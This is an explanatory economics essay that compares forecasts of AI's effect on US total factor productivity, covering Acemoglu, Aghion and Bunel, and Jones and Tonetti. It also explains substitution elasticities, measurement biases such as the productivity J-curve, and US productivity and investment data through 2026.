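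Both papers base their estimate of the saving on the same three studies. Peng and colleagues found a gain of 55.8 per cent for programmers, Noy and Zhang found 40 per cent for professionals such as analysts, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found 14 per cent for customer service staff in the first month and about 25 per cent later. Acemoglu drops the programmers because their task was too narrowly defined, and averages 40 and 14 to get 27 per cent. Aghion and Bunel average all three, using the later customer service figure, and get 40 per cent.

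A high exposed share should not be multiplied by a high saving without caution. The experiments covered writing, programming and answering customers, which language models do well. An exposed share of 60 per cent of the economy must include many tasks where AI helps much less, so an average saving of 40 per cent across all of them would be optimistic for the AI of 2024. The same objection applies less strongly to Acemoglu's estimate, because his exposed share is smaller.

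### Which inputs have aged

AI has improved a great deal since the experiments behind these numbers. The labour share is about the only input that this leaves alone.

Costs have fallen much faster than either paper assumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse report a 500-fold fall in the price of running a model, over a period in which a fall of 22 per cent a year would only have halved it. But firms that use AI also have to pay for connecting it to their records, checking its output and reorganising the work. Use is still low. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18 per cent of US firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 per cent weighted by employment. Because those firms use AI for few tasks, and only some of the time, Korinek and colleagues assume that in mid-2026 people used it on 10 per cent of the occasions when it could help. Slow adoption may now limit the gains more than cost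 does.

Their mid-2026 exposure figure of 14 per cent comes from records of which work tasks people do with Anthropic's Claude, counting a task as half if Claude only assisted. With savings of 0.30 to 0.45, their inputs imply that AI had raised US TFP by 0.25 to 0.4 per cent by the middle of 2026, which would be roughly 40 to 60 per cent of Acemoglu's total for the decade. However, the 10 per cent is a judgement, not a measurement, and halving it would halve the result.

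The saving per task has probably grown as well. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports experiments on consulting, data analysis and management tasks in which each year of progress in the leading models was associated with an 8 per cent cut in the time a task took. It extrapolates this to an average productivity gain of 175 per cent over the coming decade and uses that figure in Acemoglu's framework.

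A worker whose productivity rises by 175 per cent does 2.75 times as much in an hour and so spends 64 per cent less time on each task. The labour cost saving is therefore 64 per cent. With 19.9 per cent of GDP exposed and a labour share of 0.57, that saving would raise TFP by 7 per cent if every exposed task were worth doing with AI, or by more if people respond by buying more of the cheaper work. Using 175 per cent as the saving would give a gain of 20 per cent, but no task can save more than its whole cost. If only 23 per cent of the exposed tasks are worth doing with AI, the gain falls from 7 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

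Estimates based on what people ask chatbots are higher still. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's result with Anthropic's estimate, based on Claude usage data, of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year. Anthropic's researchers had inferred a roughly fivefold increase in productivity from conversations, but Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios at only about a quarter of that gain in logarithmic terms. They rely instead on field trials and firms at the forefront of AI use, where the gains are much smaller.

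### Acemoglu's critics and his replies

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* that, as of June 2026, Acemoglu still put the TFP gain at roughly 0.55 per cent over the next decade.

Acemoglu's main argument for caution is still that the tasks in the early experiments were easy. He calls a task easy if a good result is simple to recognise, so that AI can learn from examples of success. In hard tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there may be no objective measure of success. Treating a patient with several illnesses is a plausible example. This is a good reason to doubt that a 40 per cent saving would extend to most of the economy. But his own adjustment for hard tasks lowers the estimate by only about a fifth, which is small compared with the disagreement over exposure and costs.

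In May 2026, two years after the first draft, he said his view had changed little, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. He also cited the lack of studies showing a clear effect of AI on employment or layoffs. That is weak evidence about TFP, because a saving counts equally in the formula whether AI does a task alone or helps a worker do it faster, and helping workers need not eliminate any jobs.

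His view of AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, is relevant to how much AI has improved. In remarks to MIT Technology Review that the MIT Stone Center reprints, he called selling agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition" and said developers should build them to improve what people can do. If he is right, capable agents will add less to productivity than their test results suggest, because firms will struggle to use them.

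Critics have also objected to what he leaves out. In his model, AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks from people, helping people with their tasks, making machines better at tasks they already do, and creating new tasks. His estimate counts only the first two. He excludes improvements to machine tasks on the ground that generative AI affects different work from earlier digital technology, but the techniques behind chatbots also help to steer robots and detect card fraud.

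Jones and Tonetti raise a related difficulty. In their model, a firm hands a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as a person, so the switch saves nothing at first. The gain comes afterwards, because machines improve faster than people, by at least 5 percentage points a year in their historical data. If AI took over all the work in Acemoglu's estimate, which costs 2.5 per cent of GDP in wages, at the start of the decade and then improved 5 points a year faster than people, that faster improvement alone would add about 1.2 per cent to TFP in ten years, nearly twice his total. This is an upper bound under that assumption, since firms would not switch all at once, but an estimate that counts only a single fixed saving clearly misses some of the gain.

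Aghion and Bunel, by contrast, worry that the few large firms that already dominate the supply of data and computing power could keep out new competitors. They suggest something similar may have happened with digital technology, which raised US productivity growth for only about a decade.

### What the formula cannot count

A Domar weight is a share of present spending, so a product that does not exist yet has a weight of zero. An estimate built from 1990 cost shares, for example, could not have included smartphones. The formula also leaves out new tasks, because it measures savings on work that people already do. Acemoglu accepts that new tasks could matter more than savings on old ones, but he asks where they will come from and warns that some, such as designing online manipulation, could do harm.

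Past technologies offer a way round this, because their effects on growth included new products. Aghion and Bunel find that labour productivity growth was 1.3 points a year higher in Europe during the spread of electricity in the 1920s than before the First World War, and 0.8 points higher in the United States during the digital boom of 1996–2007 than in the previous decade. Their formula gives 0.68 points of TFP growth from AI, which becomes about 1.05 points of labour productivity growth once investment has caught up. This estimate counts only savings on existing tasks, but it is larger than the whole increase during the digital boom, so either AI will be more important than those technologies or their inputs are generous.

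The formula also leaves out most of the effect of AI on research. The United States spends about 3.5 per cent of GDP on research and development. If AI halved the cost of all of it, the formula would give a one-time saving of at most 1.75 per cent of GDP. If researchers instead kept their budgets and made more discoveries, the extra discoveries would raise productivity in every industry for years, and none of the four factors includes that gain. Aghion and Bunel say their estimate may be a lower bound for this reason.

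## Why a technology's weight changes as it improves

All these estimates use a technology's weight from before it improved, but a large improvement can raise or lower that weight. If washing a shirt becomes almost free while ironing, its complement, costs the same as before, customers send in a few more shirts, but every shirt still needs ironing, so washing's share of the bill shrinks. The weight can grow when the technology has a close substitute. For example, if trains between two cities become much cheaper and buses don't, and enough passengers switch, the railway's share of travel spending grows even though each ticket costs less.

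The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which purchases of one thing rise, relative to another, when its relative price falls by 1 per cent. If σ is 1, purchases rise as fast as the price falls, so spending shares stay the same and the fixed weight is right however large the improvement. If σ is below 1, purchases rise more slowly than the price falls, so the improving activity loses weight, and if σ is above 1, it gains weight.

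When activities are complements, the one that improves slowly limits total output, and economists call it a weak link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed when a single rubber seal failed.

### An activity with 5 per cent of costs

Suppose an activity makes up a share s of an economy's costs and becomes m times as productive. Its price falls to 1/m of what it was. If σ is the same at every price, the price of the economy's whole output falls to

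[(1−s) + s × m^(σ−1)]^(1/(1−σ))

The same workers and machines can therefore produce more in total, by the inverse of that fall:

GDP after ÷ GDP before = [(1−s) + s × m^(σ−1)]^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 1, this becomes m^s, which is Hulten's theorem with a fixed weight. The table shows the rise in GDP when s is 5 per cent.

| The activity becomes | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 (fixed weight) | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
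| 2 times as productive | 3.0% | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 100 times as productive | 9.6% | 26% | 495% |
| infinitely productive | 10.8% | no limit | no limit |
| Its share of costs after the 100-fold gain | 0.5% | 5% | 84% |

For a doubling, the three answers are close enough to ignore σ. For a hundredfold gain, they range from a tenth more GDP to nearly six times as much, even though the activity starts with the same weight in each case.

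With σ at 0.5, nearly all of the possible gain has arrived by the time the activity is 100 times as productive. As m grows, the term m^(σ−1) shrinks towards zero, and GDP approaches a ceiling of

(1−s)^(−1/(1−σ))

times its starting level. For a 5 per cent activity and σ of 0.5, that is 0.95 to the power −2, or 1.108. If σ were zero, so that people always used the activity in fixed proportion to everything else, the ceiling would be 5.3 per cent, which is just the 5 per cent of inputs set free and put to work elsewhere. The rest of the 10.8 per cent comes from using more of the activity now that it costs nothing.

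### What happens to the people no longer needed

These figures assume that the freed workers and machines find equally useful work. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, also work out the opposite extreme, in which none of them can move. The ceiling is then (1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ)), or 5.3 per cent instead of 10.8 in the example. Workers move less easily in a few months than over decades, so the right figure depends partly on the time horizon.

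Jones and Tonetti ask what would happen if AI did certain kinds of work with infinite productivity. They use the lower ceiling because they hold the output of all other tasks constant. They put software at 2 per cent of GDP and cognitive work at a third of GDP, which is half of labour's income. The table compares their assumption with the assumption that people move.

| Infinite productivity in | Workers can move? | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
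|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | No | 0.9% | 2.0% | 6.2% |
| | Yes | 2.9% | 4.1% | 8.4% |
| Cognitive work (33% of GDP) | No | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| | Yes | 78% | 125% | 406% |

Jones often presents the software result as a rule that an infinite amount of something raises GDP by its share of GDP. The rule holds only if σ is 0.5 and the programmers do no other work afterwards.

The choice hardly matters for software, where either gain is small, but it matters a lot for cognitive work. The 19 per cent gain is for an economy in which people who used to earn a third of GDP produce nothing. If they all moved to other work and were as productive there, GDP would rise by 78 per cent, which would add about 6 percentage points a year to growth over ten years. Some would be less productive in their new work, so the gain would fall somewhere in between.

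Weak links also do not guarantee small gains. If AI became infinitely productive at work that makes up 95 per cent of costs, and σ were 0.3, GDP would rise 3.6-fold if no workers changed tasks and about 72-fold if they all moved into the remaining 5 per cent. The ceiling on gains starts low and becomes very high as AI's share of the economy's work grows from a small part to nearly all of it.

### How fast the weight moves

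Few real economies have a single σ that applies to everything. Baqaee and Farhi's main result holds for any efficient economy, whatever its pattern of substitution. Hulten's theorem gives the effect on output of a small improvement, which is the activity's weight. The effect of the next small improvement is the new weight. The curvature of the relationship is therefore the rate at which the weight changes:

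change in log GDP ≈ λ × g + ½ × (change in λ per unit of g) × g²

Here λ is the activity's Domar weight and g is the change in the logarithm of its productivity. How fast λ changes depends on the activity's elasticity with every other product and on whether the economy's total sales grow relative to GDP.

For a moderate improvement, the overall gain can be calculated using the average of the activity's weights before and after. In the example with σ at 0.5, a doubling of productivity cuts the activity's weight from 5 to 3.6 per cent. The average is 4.3 per cent, which gives the correct overall gain of 3.0 per cent. For the hundredfold improvement, averaging gives 13.6 per cent instead of the correct 9.6, because most of the fall in weight happens early on. A forecast of the gain from a very large improvement therefore has to account for how the weight changes along the way.

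Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with the electricity industry. Each had sales of roughly 4 per cent of US GDP, so Hulten's theorem gives them equal importance. But shoppers could go to another supermarket if Walmart's productivity collapsed, while almost nothing works without electricity.

During the oil shocks of the 1970s, oil became scarce and its price rose much faster than its use fell, so its weight in the world economy went up. Using the weight from before the crisis, the estimated loss is 0.23 per cent of world output. Baqaee and Farhi allow for the rise in the weight and put the loss at 0.61 per cent.

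Over decades, the same mechanism slows growth. Industries where productivity grows slowly take up a growing share of spending, an effect called Baumol's cost disease. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that it reduced total US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points. Official growth accounts already include this effect because statisticians update the weights every year, but forecasters have to guess how the weights will change.

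### The share of income that went to computers

Computers are the best historical test, because no other input has improved so much for so long. Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. In the late 1990s, the share of US business income that went to computers and related technology rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent. It has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, because the price of computers has fallen even faster than their use has grown.

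A σ below 1 implies that a technology's share falls as it improves. If computing has become ten times as productive since 2000, which is about 18 years of progress at the computer industry's average rate, a σ of 2 would have raised its share from 4.3 to 31 per cent. No such rise occurred, so computing has not been a strong substitute for the rest of the economy.

The size of the fall is less informative. With σ at 0.5 and the same uses as in 2000, a tenfold gain would have cut the share to 1.4 per cent. For the share to end at 3.0 per cent with those uses, σ would have to be about 0.84. Alternatively, σ could be much lower, and new uses such as online shopping and smartphones could have replaced most of the spending lost to falling prices. This is closer to Jones and Tonetti's view, since machines in their model gain income by taking over new tasks and lose it by becoming cheaper at old ones.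 Which explanation is right matters for forecasting AI, because a low σ keeps the gains small only if AI stops being put to new uses.

### Why the switch to machines adds nothing at first

Jones and Tonetti use this idea to ask how much past growth came from automation. In their model, output combines many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1. Within each task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Machines and people each improve at their own rate in each task, and a general productivity term covers everything else, such as better quality or less waste.

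If folding a shirt by hand costs 10 cents, a laundry's owner buys a folding machine once it can do the job for 10 cents. The switch itself saves nothing, as in the objection to Acemoglu's estimate. If the machine folds a shirt for 6 cents ten years later, the 4-cent saving comes from the machine getting better at a task it already does.

For the whole economy, the contribution of a switch to TFP is the cost of doing the task with labour minus the cost of doing it with capital, divided by GDP, which is zero when the two costs are equal. What remains is

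TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

Baseline growth is the general term plus the rate at which people get better at their tasks.

This result assumes that machine costs fall smoothly. If a folding machine that cost 4 cents a shirt suddenly became available, the laundry would save 6 cents a shirt from the first day, and TFP would jump. AI may often be closer to this case, since a new model can make a task cheap that no earlier model could do. Historical accounts based on smooth change would then understate the gain at the moment of switching.

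### Freezing automation in 1950

Jones and Tonetti then suppose that machines improved after 1950 just as they actually did, but that firms automated no more tasks. In the January 2026 version of their paper, there is essentially no US TFP growth between 1950 and 2023 in this scenario.

This is surprising, because machines would still have become enormously better at the tasks they already did. But as with the 5 per cent activity, when machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and their share of income shrinks. The formula multiplies the machines' advantage by capital's share, so the growing advantage is multiplied by a share close to zero. In reality, capital's share stayed high because machines kept taking over tasks that people had done slowly and at high cost.

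In a later version, published in March 2026, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 instead of 0.5. They estimate that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and that baseline growth was at most −0.1 per cent a year. Capital's average share was 35 per cent, and 0.35 × 3.6 − 0.1 gives the actual TFP growth of 1.2 per cent a year. If automation had stopped in 1950, capital's share would have fallen to roughly zero by 2023, compared with its actual level of 42 per cent, and at least 87 per cent of TFP growth would not have happened. The same labour and capital would have produced about 12 per cent more in 2023 than in 1950, instead of 2.4 times as much.

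The loss is smaller in single industries. In farming, it is 28 per cent of TFP growth since 1950. In car manufacturing, which the authors freeze in 1987, it is 57 per cent, and in computers it is 20 per cent. This is partly because a later freeze leaves less time for the lost growth to build up.

The share of growth that came from automation depends on how automation is defined. It is zero if automation means only the moment a task switches to machines, and at least 87 per cent if it includes all later improvement on tasks that machines took over after 1950. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave in February, puts the share at around half.

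The imagined freeze would also have changed what engineers worked on. If they had known that machines could never take on a new task, they would have chosen different projects, and machines would not have improved at the same rate. Jones and Tonetti accept this and use the exercise to divide up past growth, not to predict what would have happened.

### The figure that came from ChatGPT

Every number in this calculation comes from official statistics except the share of tasks that firms had automated in each year. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring research assistants to work through the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. They asked it to list the essential tasks in each industry and then judge how far firms had automated each task at different dates.

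For the private business sector, the answers average 33 per cent of tasks in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. The share still done by people fell from 67 to 19 per cent, or by about 1.7 per cent a year. The January version opens with a warning that this method is the paper's "weak link" and that the results could change. In March the authors still called it a heroic measurement. They planned to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which would test ChatGPT's consistency but not its accuracy.

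The March version also gives the results for different assumptions:

| Private business sector | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline growth, at most | 0.4% | −0.1% | −0.9% | 1.1% |
| Machines' lead over people, at least | 2.2 points | 3.6 points | 6.2 points | 0.1 points |
| TFP growth lost by freezing, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | no figure |

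A loss of 134 per cent means TFP would have fallen without further automation. The size of the result depends on σ, but automation accounts for most of TFP growth in all three cases.

The speed of automation matters far more. If firms automated half as fast as ChatGPT estimates, people would still have been doing about 36 per cent of tasks in 2023, instead of 19 per cent. An error of that size is easy to make when judging 73 years of change across the whole economy, yet it would cut the machines' guaranteed lead to almost nothing and allow baseline growth to explain nearly all of TFP growth. Since these are bounds, automation could still have mattered a great deal, but the method could no longer show it.

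The calculation also assumes that firms tended to automate the tasks that took the most labour. Jones and Tonetti defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as long calculations, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa. The assumption is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on these industries.

### When AI could be a substitute

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement to economists' belief in weak links. Economists have fairly good evidence that σ was below 1 for past technologies. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3 on average, and recent studies that find 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that these are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because firms in the data could also respond to cheaper machines by automating more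 tasks.

Whether AI's weight rises or falls as it improves depends partly on what it replaces. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, points out that a lawyer who drafts twice as fast still has client meetings, reviews and court dates. Drafting complements those tasks. But an AI service that handled a whole case would compete with the lawyer, and clients could move to it as it became cheaper. Baqaee and Farhi make a similar distinction between industries, which tend to be complements, and firms within the same industry, which tend to be substitutes.

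Suppose an industry makes up 5 per cent of GDP, AI firms have a tenth of its sales, and AI becomes 100 times as productive. If the AI firms' work were a complement to everything else, with σ at 0.5, GDP could not rise by more than 1 per cent, however productive AI became. If customers can instead switch from human firms to AI firms with an elasticity of 2, the industry becomes 10.9 times as productive and GDP rises by 7.4 per cent. The most this industry can add to GDP while it remains a complement to the others is 10.8 per cent. Substitution within an industry therefore lets AI take over the industry quickly, but the rest of the economy still limits the gain in GDP.

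That limit weakens as AI spreads to more industries. People also change what they buy, and some may choose a cheap film made by AI over a night at the theatre. In Jones and Tonetti's model, the overall elasticity of substitution between machines and people is already higher than σ, because cheaper machines take over more tasks. If AI and robots could eventually do every task, no human weak link would remain, and the limit would disappear.

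How much this changes a forecast depends on the size of the improvement. The first row below uses Acemoglu's inputs, with AI cutting 27 per cent from labour costs worth 2.5 per cent of GDP. The second row is a hypothetical case in which AI makes work worth 10 per cent of GDP ten times as productive.

| Rise in output | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.9% |
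| Tenfold gain on 10% of GDP | 9.9% | 15% | 26% | 90% |

Acemoglu's estimate would hardly change even if he were completely wrong about σ. Estimates based on how people use chatbots depend on it much more. Adhikari reports that Anthropic's data imply speed-ups of 9 to 12 times on work that earns 18 to 20 per cent of wages. The top of Anthropic's range, 1.8 percentage points a year, assumes that σ is 1. Anthropic's researchers lower it to between 0.7 and 1.2 points when they allow for tasks where Claude fails and for bottlenecks in the rest of a job.

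Acemoglu's formula counts the fraction of time saved, which is 90 per cent for a tenfold speed-up and 99 per cent for a hundredfold one. Adhikari also notes that this understates large speed-ups, which is true if σ is 1. If σ is close to zero, so that people want hardly any more of the faster work than before, the formula is about right.

The most useful evidence would be how AI's share of total spending changes as its price falls. A share that kept rising for many years would suggest that AI is a substitute, or that it keeps finding new uses, and either would justify much higher forecasts than a fixed weight implies. But a rise in the first few years would prove little, because computers' share also rose in the late 1990s and then fell for two decades.

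## What measured productivity leaves out, and the US figures since 2023

Economists will eventually check forecasts of AI's effect against published TFP. Because TFP is a remainder, any mistake in measuring output or inputs ends up in it. TFP comes out too low if statisticians miss some output and too high if they miss an input. Some of these mistakes are as large as the effects that Acemoglu or Korinek and colleagues expect from AI, so they could hide a real effect or imitate one.

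### Harder work and market power

When orders rise, a firm usually runs its machines for longer and asks its staff to work faster before it buys more machines or hires more people. Output rises while recorded inputs barely change, so TFP rises even though the technology is the same. The laundry's gain from running its machines over lunch came from this kind of change. The opposite happens in a slump, so TFP overstates technological progress in booms and understates it in recessions.

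The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a quarterly series that tries to remove this effect. Fernald (2012), in *A quarterly, utilization-adjusted series on total factor productivity*, describes how it adjusts for workers' effort and for the number of hours a week that machines run. Nobody records effort, so the method infers it from recorded hours per worker. A manager who needs more output tends to increase both the hours and the pace of work. Subtracting estimated utilisation growth from TFP growth gives utilisation-adjusted TFP. The adjustment goes wrong if hours per worker change for some other reason.

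Market power leads growth accounting to give capital too much weight, by about six percentage points in the earlier example of a 10 per cent mark-up. This makes TFP growth look too high when hours grow faster than capital, as they can in a hiring boom, and too low when capital grows faster, as it is doing now. In the San Francisco Fed's quarterly series, US businesses' capital input grew by about 3.0 per cent over the year to mid-2026 and their hours by about 0.4 per cent, so a 10 per cent mark-up would make TFP growth look about 0.16 percentage points too low. The series does not correct for mark-ups.

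Labour's share of output in US nonfarm business fell to 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the figures began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Automation or higher profit margins could have caused the fall. Growth accounting gives capital more weight in either case, but only automation would justify the change.

### The productivity J-curve

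A firm that adopts a new technology usually has to redesign jobs, train staff and rewrite its procedures. This work is an investment because its benefits last for years, but accountants treat most of it as a running cost. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, shows that, as a result, measured productivity dips while firms are reorganising and climbs when they collect the benefits, so its path looks like a J.

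In its third year the laundry cleaned 600,600 shirts with 22 units of input, or 27,300 shirts per unit. Suppose that in the fourth year a tenth of its staff and machine time goes into reorganising the work around an AI scheduling system. It cleans 540,540 shirts with the same recorded inputs, so measured TFP falls by 10 per cent. In the fifth year all staff and machine time goes back to cleaning shirts and the new system adds 3 per cent to output, so measured TFP rises by 14 per cent. Both figures are misleading because they leave out the better way of working, which the laundry produced in the fourth year and used as an input in the fifth.

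Firms reorganise at different times, so the dip is shallower and lasts longer for a whole economy than for a single firm. In the table, hidden investment rises to 2 per cent of output over four years and then stays there. The hidden capital loses a fifth of its remaining value each year and earns 30 cents a year per dollar of its current value. Measured TFP is too low by the amount of hidden investment and too high by the return on earlier hidden investment.

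| Year | Hidden investment (% of output) | Return on earlier hidden investment (% of output) | Error in TFP level (%) | Error in TFP growth (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.15 | −0.85 | −0.35 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.42 | −1.08 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.79 | −1.21 | −0.13 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.23 | −0.77 | +0.44 |
| 6 | 2.0 | 1.58 | −0.42 | +0.35 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.09 | +0.09 | +0.23 |
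| Long run | 2.0 | 3.00 | +1.00 | 0 |

Measured growth is too low only while hidden investment is rising quickly. When that investment levels off in year five, measured growth becomes too high, although the measured level of TFP stays too low for another three years. The J-curve can therefore explain a few disappointing years, but it can't explain indefinite disappointment unless firms keep increasing their hidden investment.

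Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the idea to research, software and computer hardware. They estimated that US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9 per cent higher than in the official figures, mostly because of investment that accompanied software. The effect of AI was still small then. They inferred the hidden investment from share prices, reasoning that investors value a firm's way of working as well as its buildings and machines. That inference would be risky for AI companies today, because their share prices also reflect hopes of future profits that may have little to do with what the firms have already built.

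### Free goods, better goods and research

The US national accounts, compiled by the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), have no line for AI, as Highfill and Samuels (2026) point out in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. They list free and bundled AI services, and the lack of prices adjusted for changes in quality, among the main difficulties in measuring AI.

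As in the meal-planning example, GDP misses what a household gets from a free chatbot, so measured output and TFP are too low. If a law firm gets the same chatbot bundled with its existing software, statisticians miss this input, and the firm's measured TFP is too high. If the chatbot is made in the same country, this second error cancels out in the national total, because the software company's measured output is too low by the same amount. The error still misleads anyone who compares industries to see where AI is having an effect.

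Quality improvements cause a similar problem. A chatbot subscription may cost $20 a month for years while the model behind it gets much better, and statisticians have to judge how much more service the $20 now buys. Suppose households spend 0.1 per cent of GDP on such subscriptions, the quality doubles in a year, and statisticians record no change. Measured GDP growth that year is then too low by about 0.07 percentage points.

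For imported chips, the error has the opposite effect. If statisticians underestimate how much better this year's chips are, they understate investment and imports by the same amount, so GDP is unaffected. But they also understate the capital stock, which makes TFP look too high.

Until 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis treated a firm's software as something used up in production. Since then it has counted software as investment, as it now does research, so the spending adds to GDP. Some of the gain from better software therefore counts as a contribution from capital, and TFP understates the contribution of technology.

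AI models fall under this rule too. If OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model and records the cost as research, the accounts show an investment in intellectual property (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). OpenAI doesn't sell the model outright, so it has no market price and statisticians value it mainly at cost. A model that cost $1 billion enters the accounts at about $1 billion, even if it is ten times as useful as one that cost the same a year earlier. The difference appears only when customers pay for the model's services.

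### The US record since 2023

Output per hour in US nonfarm business rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 and was 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to the latest release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (5 November 2026). It has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019. That is faster than the 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, but close to the average of 2.1 per cent since 1947.

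Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The November release also raised growth in the second quarter from 1.4 to 2.1 per cent. A year earlier, in the third quarter of 2025, output per hour grew at a rate of 4.9 per cent, but The Productivity Institute, a British research body, estimated that it rose only 1.9 per cent over the full year to that quarter.

The San Francisco Fed's series, last updated in August 2026, shows how much utilisation matters.

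| Annual rate, per cent | 2025 Q3 | 2025 Q4 | 2026 Q1 | 2026 Q2 | All four quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| TFP | 3.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 1.1 |
| Utilisation | 1.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Utilisation-adjusted TFP | 2.4 | 0.3 | −2.1 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

On these figures, businesses used their workers and machines more intensively over the year, and TFP would otherwise have fallen slightly. The November revision to the second quarter would raise the four-quarter figure by only about 0.2 points, other things being equal. US technology presumably did not get worse, and a fall this small over one year is well within the method's error.

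A longer period gives a steadier picture. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares the years since the start of 2023 with two earlier periods, using the same data:

| Per cent a year, US business sector | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| TFP, after allowing for utilisation | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

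Output per hour has grown a full percentage point a year faster since 2023 than in the previous eighteen years, but TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of the increase. Most of the rest came from investment and utilisation, which together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double what they had before. In the boom of 1996–2004, TFP contributed by far the most to growth in output per hour.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) conclude that AI has had only a small effect on aggregate productivity so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They note that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, but they think large and lasting productivity effects are likely.

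The annual figures support their reading of the timing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in the business sector grew by 3.0 per cent in 2024, 2.2 per cent in 2025 and 2.1 per cent over the year to mid-2026. If AI had been the main cause, growth should have risen as more firms adopted it, unless something else was slowing the economy.

Other economists thought AI investment was already boosting output while hiring slowed, according to a Reuters report that ColoradoBiz carried in January 2026, when the figure of 4.9 per cent came out. Fleming (2026), in *Q1 2026*, described a revival of US productivity growth, based on a 2.9 per cent rise over the year to the first quarter. But the annual rate had dropped to 2.1 per cent by the third quarter, and a revival in output per hour could come from investment or harder work.

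Comparisons between industries should be more informative because they can show whether growth has picked up where firms use AI most. Highfill and Samuels compare the quarter of industries that use AI most with the rest, before and after 2021. Productivity growth increased more in the AI-intensive industries, and their main statistical model links AI to higher productivity. A version that dates the spread of AI differently gives weaker results. Their data end in 2023, when only 4.4 per cent of firms reported using AI, so generative AI can hardly have caused much of the difference.

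Li uses later data and finds less evidence that AI has raised productivity growth. AI adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education. Of these, only professional services contributed more to productivity growth in 2024–25 than in 2006–19.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds. Korinek and colleagues' inputs implied that AI had raised TFP by a total of 0.25 to 0.4 per cent by mid-2026, or about 0.1 percentage points a year since the start of 2023. That would be about half of the small acceleration in TFP that Li reports. It would still count as "small so far", and it would be too small to detect in a series that moves by several points from one quarter to the next.

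### How data centres enter GDP

Investment has a much more visible effect on GDP. Carpinelli and colleagues at the Bank of Italy report that US spending on information-processing equipment and software grew at an annual rate of 36 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. They cite the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that these two categories accounted for 92 per cent of the growth in US demand in the first half of that year. Such figures led to claims that AI was keeping the US economy growing.

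GDP measures production inside the country, not demand. Statisticians calculate it by adding consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracting imports because the other items include goods made abroad.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern server rack with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including the building, power and cooling, and that the rack itself accounts for about two thirds of this. If an American company buys the rack from a factory in Mexico, investment rises by $4.5 million and imports by $3 million. GDP rises by at most $1.5 million, and by less if part of the money paid for land, because GDP counts only what is produced.

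Technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to US GDP growth in the first quarter of 2025, or about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. The net contribution was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 in the third. Carpinelli and colleagues put the net contribution at around a fifth of GDP growth over the nine months, although adding up their quarterly figures gives nearer 15 per cent. Household consumption contributed more than technology investment in every quarter.

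The net figure may be a little too low. An American company designs many of the chips that Asian factories make, and some of its earnings from the designs should count as US exports of services. If companies record such earnings abroad, US GDP leaves them out.

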